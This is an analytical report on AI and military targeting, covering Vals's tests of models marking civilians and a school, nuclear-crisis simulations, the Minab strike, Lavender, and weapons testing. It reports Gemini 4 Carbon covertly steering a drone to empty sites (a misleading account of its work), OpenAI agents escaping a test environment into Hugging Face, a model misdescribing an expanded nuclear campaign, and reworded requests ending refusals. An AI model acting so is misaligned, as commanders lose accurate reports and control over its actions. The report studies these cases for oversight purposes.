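| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% | 0% |

Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zekada korkutan sonuç! Sivilleri ve ambulansları askeri hedef olarak işaretledi* points out that the drone percentages measure how willing the models were to mark anything, not how often they marked civilians. A model that marked every tank and nothing else would also score highly. Vals reports that models "often" targeted civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers, but press accounts of the study give examples, not rates. In one scene, Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians, and in others it marked ambulances and medical staff.

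The Minab figures are easier to interpret because there is a definite wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, twice as often as any model from another developer. With so few trials, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent, and Kimi and DeepSeek differ by only one trial. All the trials used the same site, so the results don't show how often a model would mark other schools.

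OpenAI's three models never marked the school under plain instructions, but this seems to reflect unwillingness to name targets more than a better reading of the photographs. They mostly refused or returned empty lists when Vals asked for targets, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026). Models often stopped refusing when the researchers changed their request, and OpenAI's models then marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 trials.

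Anthropic's models have also become more likely to mark targets. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of its satellite responses, compared with 92 percent for Opus 5.5. Over the same period, the rate for SpaceXAI's Grok models fell from 44 to 13 percent. Vals links the rise in Anthropic's rate to the company's January 2026 rewrite of its constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. Vals says the new version dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The rewrite may explain the rise, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 probably differ in many other ways. Sonnet 5.5 also came out after the rewrite, and it marked targets in the drone scenes half as often as Opus 5.5.

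### Reporting people who then die

Vals's third test most closely resembles an agent at work. A model looked at pictures from an observation drone at 30 locations and reported whether people were visible. Whenever it answered yes, the next picture showed the same place after a strike, with craters and people lying still. GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in round 7, GPT-6.1 Sol in round 9 and Claude Opus 5.5 in round 18. Five models continued to the end.

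By then Opus 5.5 had helped identify four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. It wrote that "my answers appear to be serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people", according to *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, NDTV's reprint of a Bloomberg report. Kimi's reasoning on one of the aftermath pictures included the words "Must not overthink safety". NDTV attributes similar phrases to the researchers' prompts, but Vals shows them in the models' own reasoning.

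The models that carried on were following the literal instruction, which was only to determine whether people were visible. Vals hadn't given them a commander's intent to follow. But the pictures made the purpose fairly obvious, and it influenced some models more than others.

In one version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also chose where the drone flew next. Albeu reports that after a few rounds, Carbon sent the drone only to places without people, apparently to avoid refusing outright. An officer watching the results would have seen a working drone that kept finding nobody. This should worry an operator more than an open refusal, which a commander can respond to by giving the job to someone else. If the drone keeps finding nobody, the commander may wrongly conclude that an area is empty, and soldiers who then walk into it could be killed.

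### Who was asking?

The study involved no weapon. Vals says it didn't specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real American military work. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* notes that the study used commercial models, not any versions that developers might supply to armed forces. The tests also left out the legal checks and human reviewers normally involved before a marked building is struck.

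The same answer from a model can be right for one user and wrong for another. A model that marks a school as a military target may have misread the photograph. A model that marks real tanks for an anonymous customer has read the photograph correctly but helped someone its developer forbids it to help. A model that refuses to mark targets for an officer whose government has a contract for such work has failed an authorized user. Vals's figures for marked targets combine the first two problems, and its tests could not detect the third because they included no authorized users.

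| Response to the Minab photographs | Anonymous user of the public model | Analyst whom the developer has agreed to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Marks only the compound | Breaks the developer's rules | Does what the analyst wants |
| Marks the compound and the school | Breaks the rules and marks a wrong target | Proposes a target the analyst doesn't want |
| Refuses | Keeps to the rules | Fails the analyst openly |
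| Returns an empty list | Keeps to the rules | Fails the analyst, who may conclude that there are no targets |

A model that wrongly marks an ambulance as a target may have mistaken it for an army truck, or may have recognised it as an ambulance and marked it anyway. Better training pictures might fix the first problem but would not fix the second. Testers could tell the two apart by asking the model to name every object in the scene, without mentioning targets. They could then repeat the targeting request with and without proof that the user was authorised.

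The developers' replies were mainly about people breaking their usage rules. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said the examples were "very clearly" against its rules. It said it bans users who do such things and had begun work on more safeguards before the report came out. It also said the study assesses Claude's image recognition, not its competence in real military operations. Anthropic's latest rules, which bar people from using Claude to build targeting software, took effect on 12 November, after Vals had sent its results to several of the developers. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models and is developing safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google said it prohibits using its models in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. SpaceXAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg.

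These measures could stop some forbidden uses, but they would not make the models better at recognising a school. That matters because OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have agreed to supply models for classified Pentagon work, whereas Anthropic fell out with the department over terms of use. Anthropic says today's frontier systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, even for authorised users. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further, saying that generative AI is too flawed for targeting in general and that its outputs are often only 50 percent accurate. She doesn't tie that figure to a particular task, so it can't be compared with the Minab results.

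EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that general-purpose models are also too slow, and need too much computing power, to guide a drone in real time. But they don't have to run on the drone. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones in which a small vision model on a cheap computer makes the split-second judgments while other software runs in the cloud. Vals is more worried that people will use large models to label battlefield footage and then train small models on the labels. If a large model labels ambulances as targets, a drone trained on those labels may learn to attack ambulances, and its operators may never have seen the mislabeled pictures.

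### Models as heads of state

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated 21 crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, each against another model or a copy of itself. Each turn, each leader predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

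In 95 percent of these games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations in which nobody uses a weapon. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. These figures are consistent with 14 results per model, 12 from games against rivals and two from the game in which it played both sides. One different result would change a model's figure by about seven points. Payne also reports that 86 percent of all games ended in a knockout, which is separate from Claude's 86 percent.

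All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

We can't learn much about obedience from these results, because the models had no superior to obey. A model that uses a nuclear weapon while playing a head of state hasn't exceeded anyone's orders. The simulations are better evidence of what a model might do when an order, such as "maintain air superiority", doesn't specify the methods. They suggest that an agent might choose methods its commander would find extreme, although a game with imaginary casualties is a poor guide to how it would act in a real headquarters.

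Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. If the effect is real, it matters for ordinary military orders, which usually have a deadline. An agent that respects its limits at first might interpret them more loosely when the deadline is close and the target hasn't been destroyed.

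In one game, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". Payne treats this as a gap between the model's intent and the outcome. A real commander who read only the model's summary could approve a far larger campaign than they intended.

Payne cites two 2024 studies that found similar tendencies in older models. In one, by Rivera and colleagues, several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. In the other, by Lamparth and colleagues, models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

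### Agents that exceed their task

Civilian tests in 2026 have produced a clearer case of agents going beyond what people had authorised. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), a commentary from Foreign Policy In Focus, recounts that in July experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, so hacking was part of their task, but Hugging Face had no part in the test. A drone would make a similar error if it was ordered to destroy tanks in one valley and pursued them into the next.

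An agent may cross a boundary simply because doing so helps with its task and nothing prevents it, as with the imaginary drone that flies behind a hill to avoid a veto. The attack therefore doesn't require a rebellious motive, although the commentary describes the agents as acting "of their own volition".

The case applies only partly to military agents. A model that can only label photographs cannot leave its task in this way, while an agent that can direct sensors and drones has more opportunity to do so, depending on what its tools allow. Hacking tests also reward finding a way past barriers, so agents may exceed their scope more often in these tests than in routine work. But military agents also face barriers, and one that is good at getting around jamming and blocked roads might also get around a no-strike zone.

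A lock that the model can't alter can stop a drone from firing without approval, and a similar lock could keep an agent's drones inside a marked area. But it would not protect a school that nobody had put on the no-strike list.

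## Can human supervision keep targeting to what the commander meant?

The main argument for human supervision is that a supervisor can notice that a machine is pursuing the wrong goal, or that circumstances have changed since the commander gave the order. For example, a person looking at a building might notice that it is a school even if the no-strike list omits it.

In the best-known example, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's nuclear early-warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that ground radar had not confirmed the launch and that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, which the software didn't take into account. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile exhaust, though Petrov didn't know that when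 he made his report.

### What a supervisor needs

Diplomats and campaigners often call the standard they want "meaningful human control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, define it as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. Drawing on earlier reviews, they say most definitions require trained operators with clear information, a way to intervene and enough time to use it, a predictable and well-tested system, and a framework of accountability. States have never agreed on a definition, and the UN group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

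Human supervisors most obviously need time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the information on their screen was wrong.

More review time would help only if the supervisor could learn something the machine had missed. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A reviewer with separate information who catches 80 percent of the mistakes will leave 10 wrong targets. But if 40 of the mistakes come from a database that the reviewer also relies on, the reviewer will catch only 8 of the other 10, leaving 42. A second and third reviewer using the same database would hardly lower that number.

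The supervisor also needs the authority to stop an attack, in practice as well as on paper. If supervisors have to justify every rejection but no approvals, they will probably approve too many attacks. Stopping a weapon after launch requires a working data link, and without one, a drone can only be supervised before it takes off.

### When people defer to the machine

Even a supervisor with time, authority and a good link may accept what the machine proposes, a tendency called automation bias. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it was marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could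 change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

The robot disagreed at random, and when it did, participants changed their answer about 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Suppose someone who is right 70 percent of the time alone switches in 60 percent of disagreements, whether or not their first answer was correct. If the robot's answers are random, that person's accuracy falls to 58 percent.

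Participants had to rely on a fleeting memory, so they had little reason to stick to their answers when the robot disagreed. They also weren't trained targeting officers. The experiment is good evidence that people defer to a machine when they are unsure, but it doesn't show how often an experienced analyst would defer with a photograph and an hour to study it.

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. This is an argument for thorough training, since a short introductory course might produce operators who trust the software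 too much.

Deferring to a machine can be sensible. If software is right 95 percent of the time and an analyst 80 percent, the analyst will make fewer mistakes by always accepting the software's answer. But an analyst who does this provides no safeguard against the software's errors. To provide one, they have to catch some of the 5 percent of cases in which the software is wrong, which requires information or knowledge that the software lacks.

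Armies could measure how well their supervisors reject wrong targets by planting known false targets among the system's real proposals, with no weapon connected to the false ones. Airport security managers test screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. Neither missile was an autonomous weapon. US Central Command had fired on coordinates from an intelligence database that still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The article is strongly partisan and relays reporting by larger outlets.

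The school and the compound were one site in 2013, but by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls.

One analyst did notice changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. Other people reviewed the building several times over the following years, but none of them updated the database. Targeting staff were using seven-year-old imagery.

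According to IBTimes UK, Bloomberg reported in September that "flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI" had contributed to the strike. The AI was the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff process possible targets faster. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that some CENTCOM personnel had expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence. It adds that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

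Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may well be true, and it is consistent with the finding. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says wasn't the company's job. This is a less familiar kind of automation bias than accepting a wrong answer. Palantir has since developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

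CNN's reporting complicates this explanation. Its sources said the Pentagon's databases contained warnings that some Iranian target records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets, according to KEYT, and said it had contributed directly to the strike on the school. Both accounts could be true, since some people may have trusted the software too much while others ignored the warnings. But the two problems call for different remedies, because training against automation bias would do little to stop a commander who sees a correct warning and proceeds.

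US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't measure the time available for each check, because many people worked on the target list and much of the work came earlier. But officials said the pace left less time to complete checks, which must have made supervision harder.

American doctrine also makes target vetting optional, though it is one of the most relevant checks. In vetting, officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this for the first day of a war. CENTCOM did vet targets beforehand, so the school either wasn't vetted or passed. CENTCOM's ten-person civilian-harm team had also been cut to one, though the command later refilled some posts, according to ProPublica reporting recounted by Straight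 Arrow News.

All the findings about Maven and the databases come from leaks, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. In March a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and a formal investigation followed, according to Michigan Public (2026). Investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then came from having to examine failures that went back years, as Egypt Independent reports. In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. It was still unpublished on 27 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

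The United States has not accepted responsibility either, although CENTCOM's commander linked the impact to an American attack when he testified in May. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to consider it a possible war crime. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

Reported death tolls differ. The UN mission used a count that the Minab prosecutor released on 9 April, according to Báo Gia Lai's Vietnamese report *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*.

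| Source of the count | Children | Total dead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor | 120 | 156 | Báo Gia Lai, Crust News |
| Amnesty International | 120 | 156 | Straight Arrow News |
| Iranian state media | 168 | 182 | Egypt Independent |
| NPR, in March | "many" | At least 165 | Michigan Public |
| Bloomberg, in June | About 120 | Nearly 200 | Los Angeles Times |

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. Besides the pupils, it lists 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* puts the number of children at 123. It also reports that searchers recovered more than 1,000 human remains and body parts, which may help explain why the early counts varied.

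The missiles seem to have hit the targets on the approved list. Assuming the commanders meant to destroy a naval facility, the error happened earlier, when a school remained mislabeled in a database. The people who approved the targets did not correct the error because they relied on the same record. Those with better information, such as the analyst in 2019, had no part in the decision.

### Lavender

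Apparently, the reviewers for Israel's Lavender system could have looked for more information, but their superiors didn't expect them to. The main account is Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members and looked for others with similar traits, such as changing phones often. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Lavender produced names and people carried out the strikes, so it was not an autonomous weapon.

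The army approved wide use of the list after checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that about 90 percent were correct. Some of the people marked by mistake were police officers, civil defence workers or relatives of militants. Others had the same name as a militant or a phone that had once belonged to one.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. He described his role as a rubber stamp. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

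If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. Checking that each target was a man would catch only the wrong names that belonged to women. If one wrong name in ten belonged to a woman, a perfect reviewer would remove 370 names and leave 3,330. Checking sex more carefully would not have helped much, because reviewers needed to establish whether the man was a militant, which takes far longer than 20 seconds.

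The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture quoted in Abraham's article. In it, an officer of Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that used known militants to find new ones. Like the army, he said that people made the decisions.

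Later reporting has supported part of the officers' account. Abraham's sources had said the army was willing to risk 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. In December 2024, a New York Times investigation by Patrick Kingsley and colleagues found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said it had acted lawfully. But no outside body seems to have audited Lavender's list, so the 10 percent and 20-second figures still depend on what Abraham's sources said.

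If they are right, Lavender is a weaker example of software escaping supervision than it first appears. The commanders decided to use the list despite having an estimate of how often it was wrong. They presumably didn't want to kill any particular police officer by mistake, but they accepted that such mistakes would happen. Human approval may have done exactly what they wanted, which was to keep the strikes moving. But a 20-second check seems very hard to defend as meeting the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

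### Why armies supervise less

Jamming is the simplest reason human supervision can fail, because it disables any weapon that needs an operator's approval for every shot. Hepworth and colleagues therefore regard designs that depend on constant control as brittle. Last-mile autonomy, which lets the weapon finish its approach without the operator, is only a partial answer, because the operator can't change the decision in the last few hundred metres.

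Proposing targets faster puts pressure on human review even where communications are good. Suppose ten officers each work eight hours a day and together review 50 proposed targets, which allows 96 minutes of staff time per target. If new software produces 500 proposals a day and the army hires nobody, that falls to less than ten minutes. The officers then become the bottleneck, and their commander will be tempted to shorten the review further or drop it. Davidovic argues that a review at the end can't make up for what happened earlier. If an AI agent has already chosen which reports to rely on and how to combine them, the officer is approving a result that can be checked only by going back through those choices.

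The US targeting doctrine of April 2026, which foresees AI initiating actions under human monitoring, reflects both pressures. The document is unclassified but the Pentagon has not released it; Bloomberg reviewed it for a report that NDTV carried. According to a new chapter on the future, faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

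The drafters also urge caution about "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and hold commanders responsible for following the law of war whichever automated tools they use. They want unambiguous ethical guidelines for decisions made with AI but don't supply any. The document has a new section on reducing civilian harm, although it isn't clear whether lessons from Minab influenced it.

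Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. But the official didn't define "critical", and the department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop for such decisions. Having a human in the loop is also limited reassurance, because people approved the target in Minab.

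### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think armies should aim for "meaningful human command" instead of meaningful human control. Under this approach, a commander sets the purpose and the limits in advance, and the machine acts on its own within them. They argue that constant oversight needs a link that the enemy can jam, and that it takes away the speed that made autonomy attractive.

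The model is mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's overall philosophy of command. A commander explains the desired result, the constraints and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to find a way. An earlier version of the idea, by the researcher Kate Devitt, borrows from medicine, where patients can write down in advance which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak. A commander could likewise specify what a weapon may do in a range of situations.

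This has the advantage of moving human judgment to a time when people can still think, consult lawyers and look at new photographs, and it suits a drone that will soon lose contact. But mission command works among soldiers partly because they share training and experience, and trust each other. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't trust anyone, and they cite an assessment that shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply to machines only in some contexts. A machine is more likely to misinterpret its orders in complicated surroundings, where a commander most needs it to interpret them correctly.

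In Minab, an advance limit on the quality of the evidence would have worked better than one on the type of target. If the commander had ordered "attack no schools", the missiles would still have hit the school, because the database listed it as a military site. The commander could instead have forbidden strikes on any building without imagery from the past 90 days. Software can check the date of a photograph far more reliably than it can interpret a commander's purpose, and it can do so for 1,000 targets in a moment. Some targeting experts also want automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any discrepancy.

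Such a rule would have stopped the strike only if nobody could waive it for convenience. If CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings about old data and overrode them. An advance limit therefore has to bind the commander as well as the machine, perhaps by requiring a second officer from outside the strike's chain of command to sign each exception. On the first day of a war, the delay might leave some real military targets standing, and a commander might reasonably fear that the missiles at those sites would be used before anyone had checked.

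Lavender is a harder case for the proposal. According to the officers, commanders had decided in advance to kill militants down to the lowest rank, to accept that about one name in ten would be wrong, and to limit how many civilians each strike could endanger. The strikes could kill thousands of people by mistake and still stay within those limits. Better command would have carried out the policy more consistently, but it would have protected people wrongly listed only if someone had required the commanders to choose stricter limits.

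## What can testing and rules guarantee before a weapon is used?

A limit that a commander sets in advance is useful only if the weapon stays within it, so armies test weapons before fielding them. At best, tests show that a weapon probably attacks the wrong target less often than some stated rate. They can't prove that it never will, and showing a low rate takes a very large number of trials.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

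Suppose a weapon has a fixed probability p of making an unintended engagement each time it has the chance. Its probability of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does so, testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would make this result less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a rate of one failure in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, as with the drone in Sweden, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

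An army that made 200,000 attacks a year with a weapon that met the one-in-10,000 standard could still expect up to 20 unintended ones. Testing to even that standard requires 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than four years at 20 trials a day. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so testers would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

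A weapon that only just meets the standard has a 5 percent chance of passing this test, which requires 30,000 trials without a mistake. A weapon ten times as reliable has a chance of about 74 percent. Designers therefore have to build something much more reliable than the standard requires, or run a longer test that allows a few failures.

The trials also have to give the weapon a chance to go wrong. Flying a drone over a range that contains only a tank can't show whether it would attack a bus. The trials have to be independent too. If testers run 1,000 trials in each of 30 landscapes, and the software's main fault depends on the landscape, the 30,000 trials count as only 30 independent tests for that fault. Even if the fault never appears, it could still affect nearly 10 percent of all landscapes.

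A weapon can have a good overall record and still fail often in rare conditions. If 1 percent of the 30,000 trials take place in fog and the weapon fails in none of them, those 300 trials support only the claim that its failure rate in fog is at most one in 100. A commander planning an attack in fog should go by that figure rather than the overall rate.

### When the test no longer describes the weapon

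Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for showing that none are left. Browne and Bailey expect AI systems to need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and think modern simulators make broad testing more feasible. Computers can run 30,000 simulated attacks overnight, but the 3/n bound then applies only to the failure rate in simulation. If the simulator leaves out glare on wet roads, and glare causes one wrong attack in 500, a million clean runs won't reveal it. Testers can compare the simulator with real flights, but 300 real flights can't exclude a fault that appears once in 500.

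Software updates cause a different problem, because the 3/n bound assumes that p stays the same and a new version may change it. Strictly, the count of trials restarts with each version. Suppose an army updates its drones every two weeks to keep up with the enemy's jamming and can run 100 trials a day. Each version gets 1,400 trials, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 470. Engineers can carry over some of the old evidence if, for instance, a change affects only the radio. This is harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining it on a few new pictures can alter how it classifies others.

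If a weapon keeps learning after deployment, there may be no fixed version to test. Two identical drones could behave differently after a month on different fronts. Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready when an army fielded it can become "un-ready" later, and they want armies to track versions and monitor performance throughout a system's life. The simplest solution is to stop the learning before testing begins. The army then knows what it has tested, but its drones won't adapt when the enemy changes its camouflage.

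Some faults won't appear in ordinary trials, no matter how many are run. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, included enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure. If an enemy has planted code that activates on a certain date, the weapon will behave normally until then. Looking for such code requires inspecting the software and its suppliers.

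### Testing for intent itself

Testers have to be able to recognize a failure. This is straightforward for a missile that must hit a marked truck, but harder for a weapon that interprets an order, because testers first have to establish what the order meant.

Browne and Bailey build on technology readiness levels, the Pentagon's nine-step scale for how mature a technology is. Level 7 means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment. They point out that an AI system could reach that level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would add five gates that a system must pass before deployment, the first being alignment with the goals and limits that commanders set. Testers would put the system through many scenarios designed to provoke a forbidden action and fail it if it took one.

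Browne and Bailey think armies could partly do this with current tools, but their framework is only a proposal. Its test results would also be statistically uncertain, because a system that breaks no rule in 1,000 scenarios might still break a rule in one of every 333. Scenarios can check only the limits that somebody has thought to write down, which leaves out much of what an operator takes for granted.

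Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a score for military agents that run on language models. A panel of operators writes instructions in ordinary words and records exactly what each one means. A second team invents misleading circumstances, such as false intelligence reports, that might push the agent towards a different reading. The agent receives each instruction with and without them, and evaluators infer from its actions how it understood the instruction. They rate the distance d between the two meanings from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The Interpretive Alignment Score for N instructions is:

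IAS = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/N

Suppose the instruction is "Keep the enemy off the bridge until noon", and the panel meant the agent to attack vehicles trying to cross. An agent that blows up the bridge has misread the order badly, so d might be 0.9. Attacking the crossing vehicles but also chasing those that have turned back is a less serious misreading, though evaluators could disagree over whether d should be 0.2 or 0.6. Sahoo lists the design of this distance measure among the unsolved problems.

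An average can also hide the errors that matter most. An agent scores 0.95 if it reads 95 of 100 instructions perfectly and completely misreads the other five, or if it is off by 0.05 on every instruction. In the first case, it might destroy five bridges. Testers would do better to report the worst readings separately and to give the same instructions to experienced officers. If officers score only 0.9 against the panel, a requirement of 0.99 for software would measure agreement with the panel's habits more than understanding.

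The score is untried. Sahoo says his measures still need to be calibrated with real agents, and the figures in his paper, including a starting score of 0.95, come from a hypothetical surveillance mission at a river crossing. Testers have established methods for measuring error rates in recognition, but no comparable method yet for measuring whether a weapon interpreted an order correctly.

### Reliable for whom?

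Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that people should ask whether a system is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user, so a reliability figure for the weapon alone may also be the wrong thing to look for. He thinks critics who call autonomous weapons too unreliable to use are judging the machine apart from the military organisation around it. He wants to compare people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones.

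The recognition software with a 2 percent false-alarm rate illustrates his point, since its precision depended on how many of the vehicles were military. The same drone is reliable if an officer keeps it to a road used mostly by the enemy's army, but not if the officer sends it down a road full of civilian traffic.

Wood's argument makes testing harder because tests have to include the weapon's users. A result from expert crews may not hold for conscripts with a week's training. Manufacturers can also use the argument to blame any accident on a bad choice by the user. But it helps explain why one certificate can't cover every use of a weapon. An army would need to state the tasks, places and crews for which it has evidence, and treat any other use as untested.

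### What limits buy

Armies can rarely run enough trials to establish a very low failure rate, but they can limit how much harm a failure could do. The usual limits are on where a weapon may attack, how long it stays active, what types of target it may attack and how many attacks it may make.

Suppose a drone searches a valley of 100 square kilometres for four hours. Fifty civilian vehicles drive through the valley each hour, so it sees 200 of them, and with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent it will wrongly flag four on average. Each limit changes that number in a different way:

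| Limit | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged, on average | Other benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – | – |
| Half the area | 2 | The commander can study the area more closely | Jamming may leave the drone unsure where it is |
| Half the time | 2 | The commander's information is fresher | Targets that arrive late escape |
| Tanks only, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent | 0.2 | Few civilian objects look like tanks | Enemy trucks get through |
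| One attack | Up to 4, but the drone can attack at most one | The worst case is known | The one attack may be the wrong one |

The reductions from the area and time limits multiply, so applying both brings the expected number down to one. These figures assume that traffic is spread evenly over the valley. Excluding the half that contains the village would lower the number further, and excluding the empty half would barely change it.

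In this example, restricting the type of target helps most, because it removes the lookalikes. It also makes testing easier, because testers can match the conditions of use much more closely for a drone that attacks only tanks, in one valley, in daylight, than for one that may attack any vehicle anywhere.

A cap on the number of attacks is the only one of the four limits that works when the testers were wrong about the false-alarm rate, although it doesn't make any attack more accurate. The cap has to apply to the whole force, because if an army launches 500 drones with the same fault, a limit of one attack each still allows 500 wrong attacks.

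These limits are only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces them. A clock that disarms the weapon after an hour is simple and hard to interfere with. A boundary on a map depends on navigation, which an enemy may be able to jam or falsify. A limit on target types depends on the same recognition software whose mistakes it is meant to contain. Limits also can't correct a bad choice of target. Russian operators seem to have set a fairly narrow area for the drones they sent to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where three civilians died.

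### The Pentagon's review

The U.S. Department of Defense has one of the most detailed public procedures for deciding whether an autonomous weapon is ready. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires two rounds of senior approval for many of these weapons, such as a drone that searches a marked area for tanks and attacks them by itself.

Before formal development begins, three officials have to approve the drone: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Engineers then build and test it. The tests have to give "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, that it finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended, and that failures are rare and limited in their effects. Its controls must be easy for trained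 operators to understand, and must show them the state of the system and how to switch its functions off. The service that develops the drone has to certify that its operators have been trained. Lawyers check the drone against domestic and international law.

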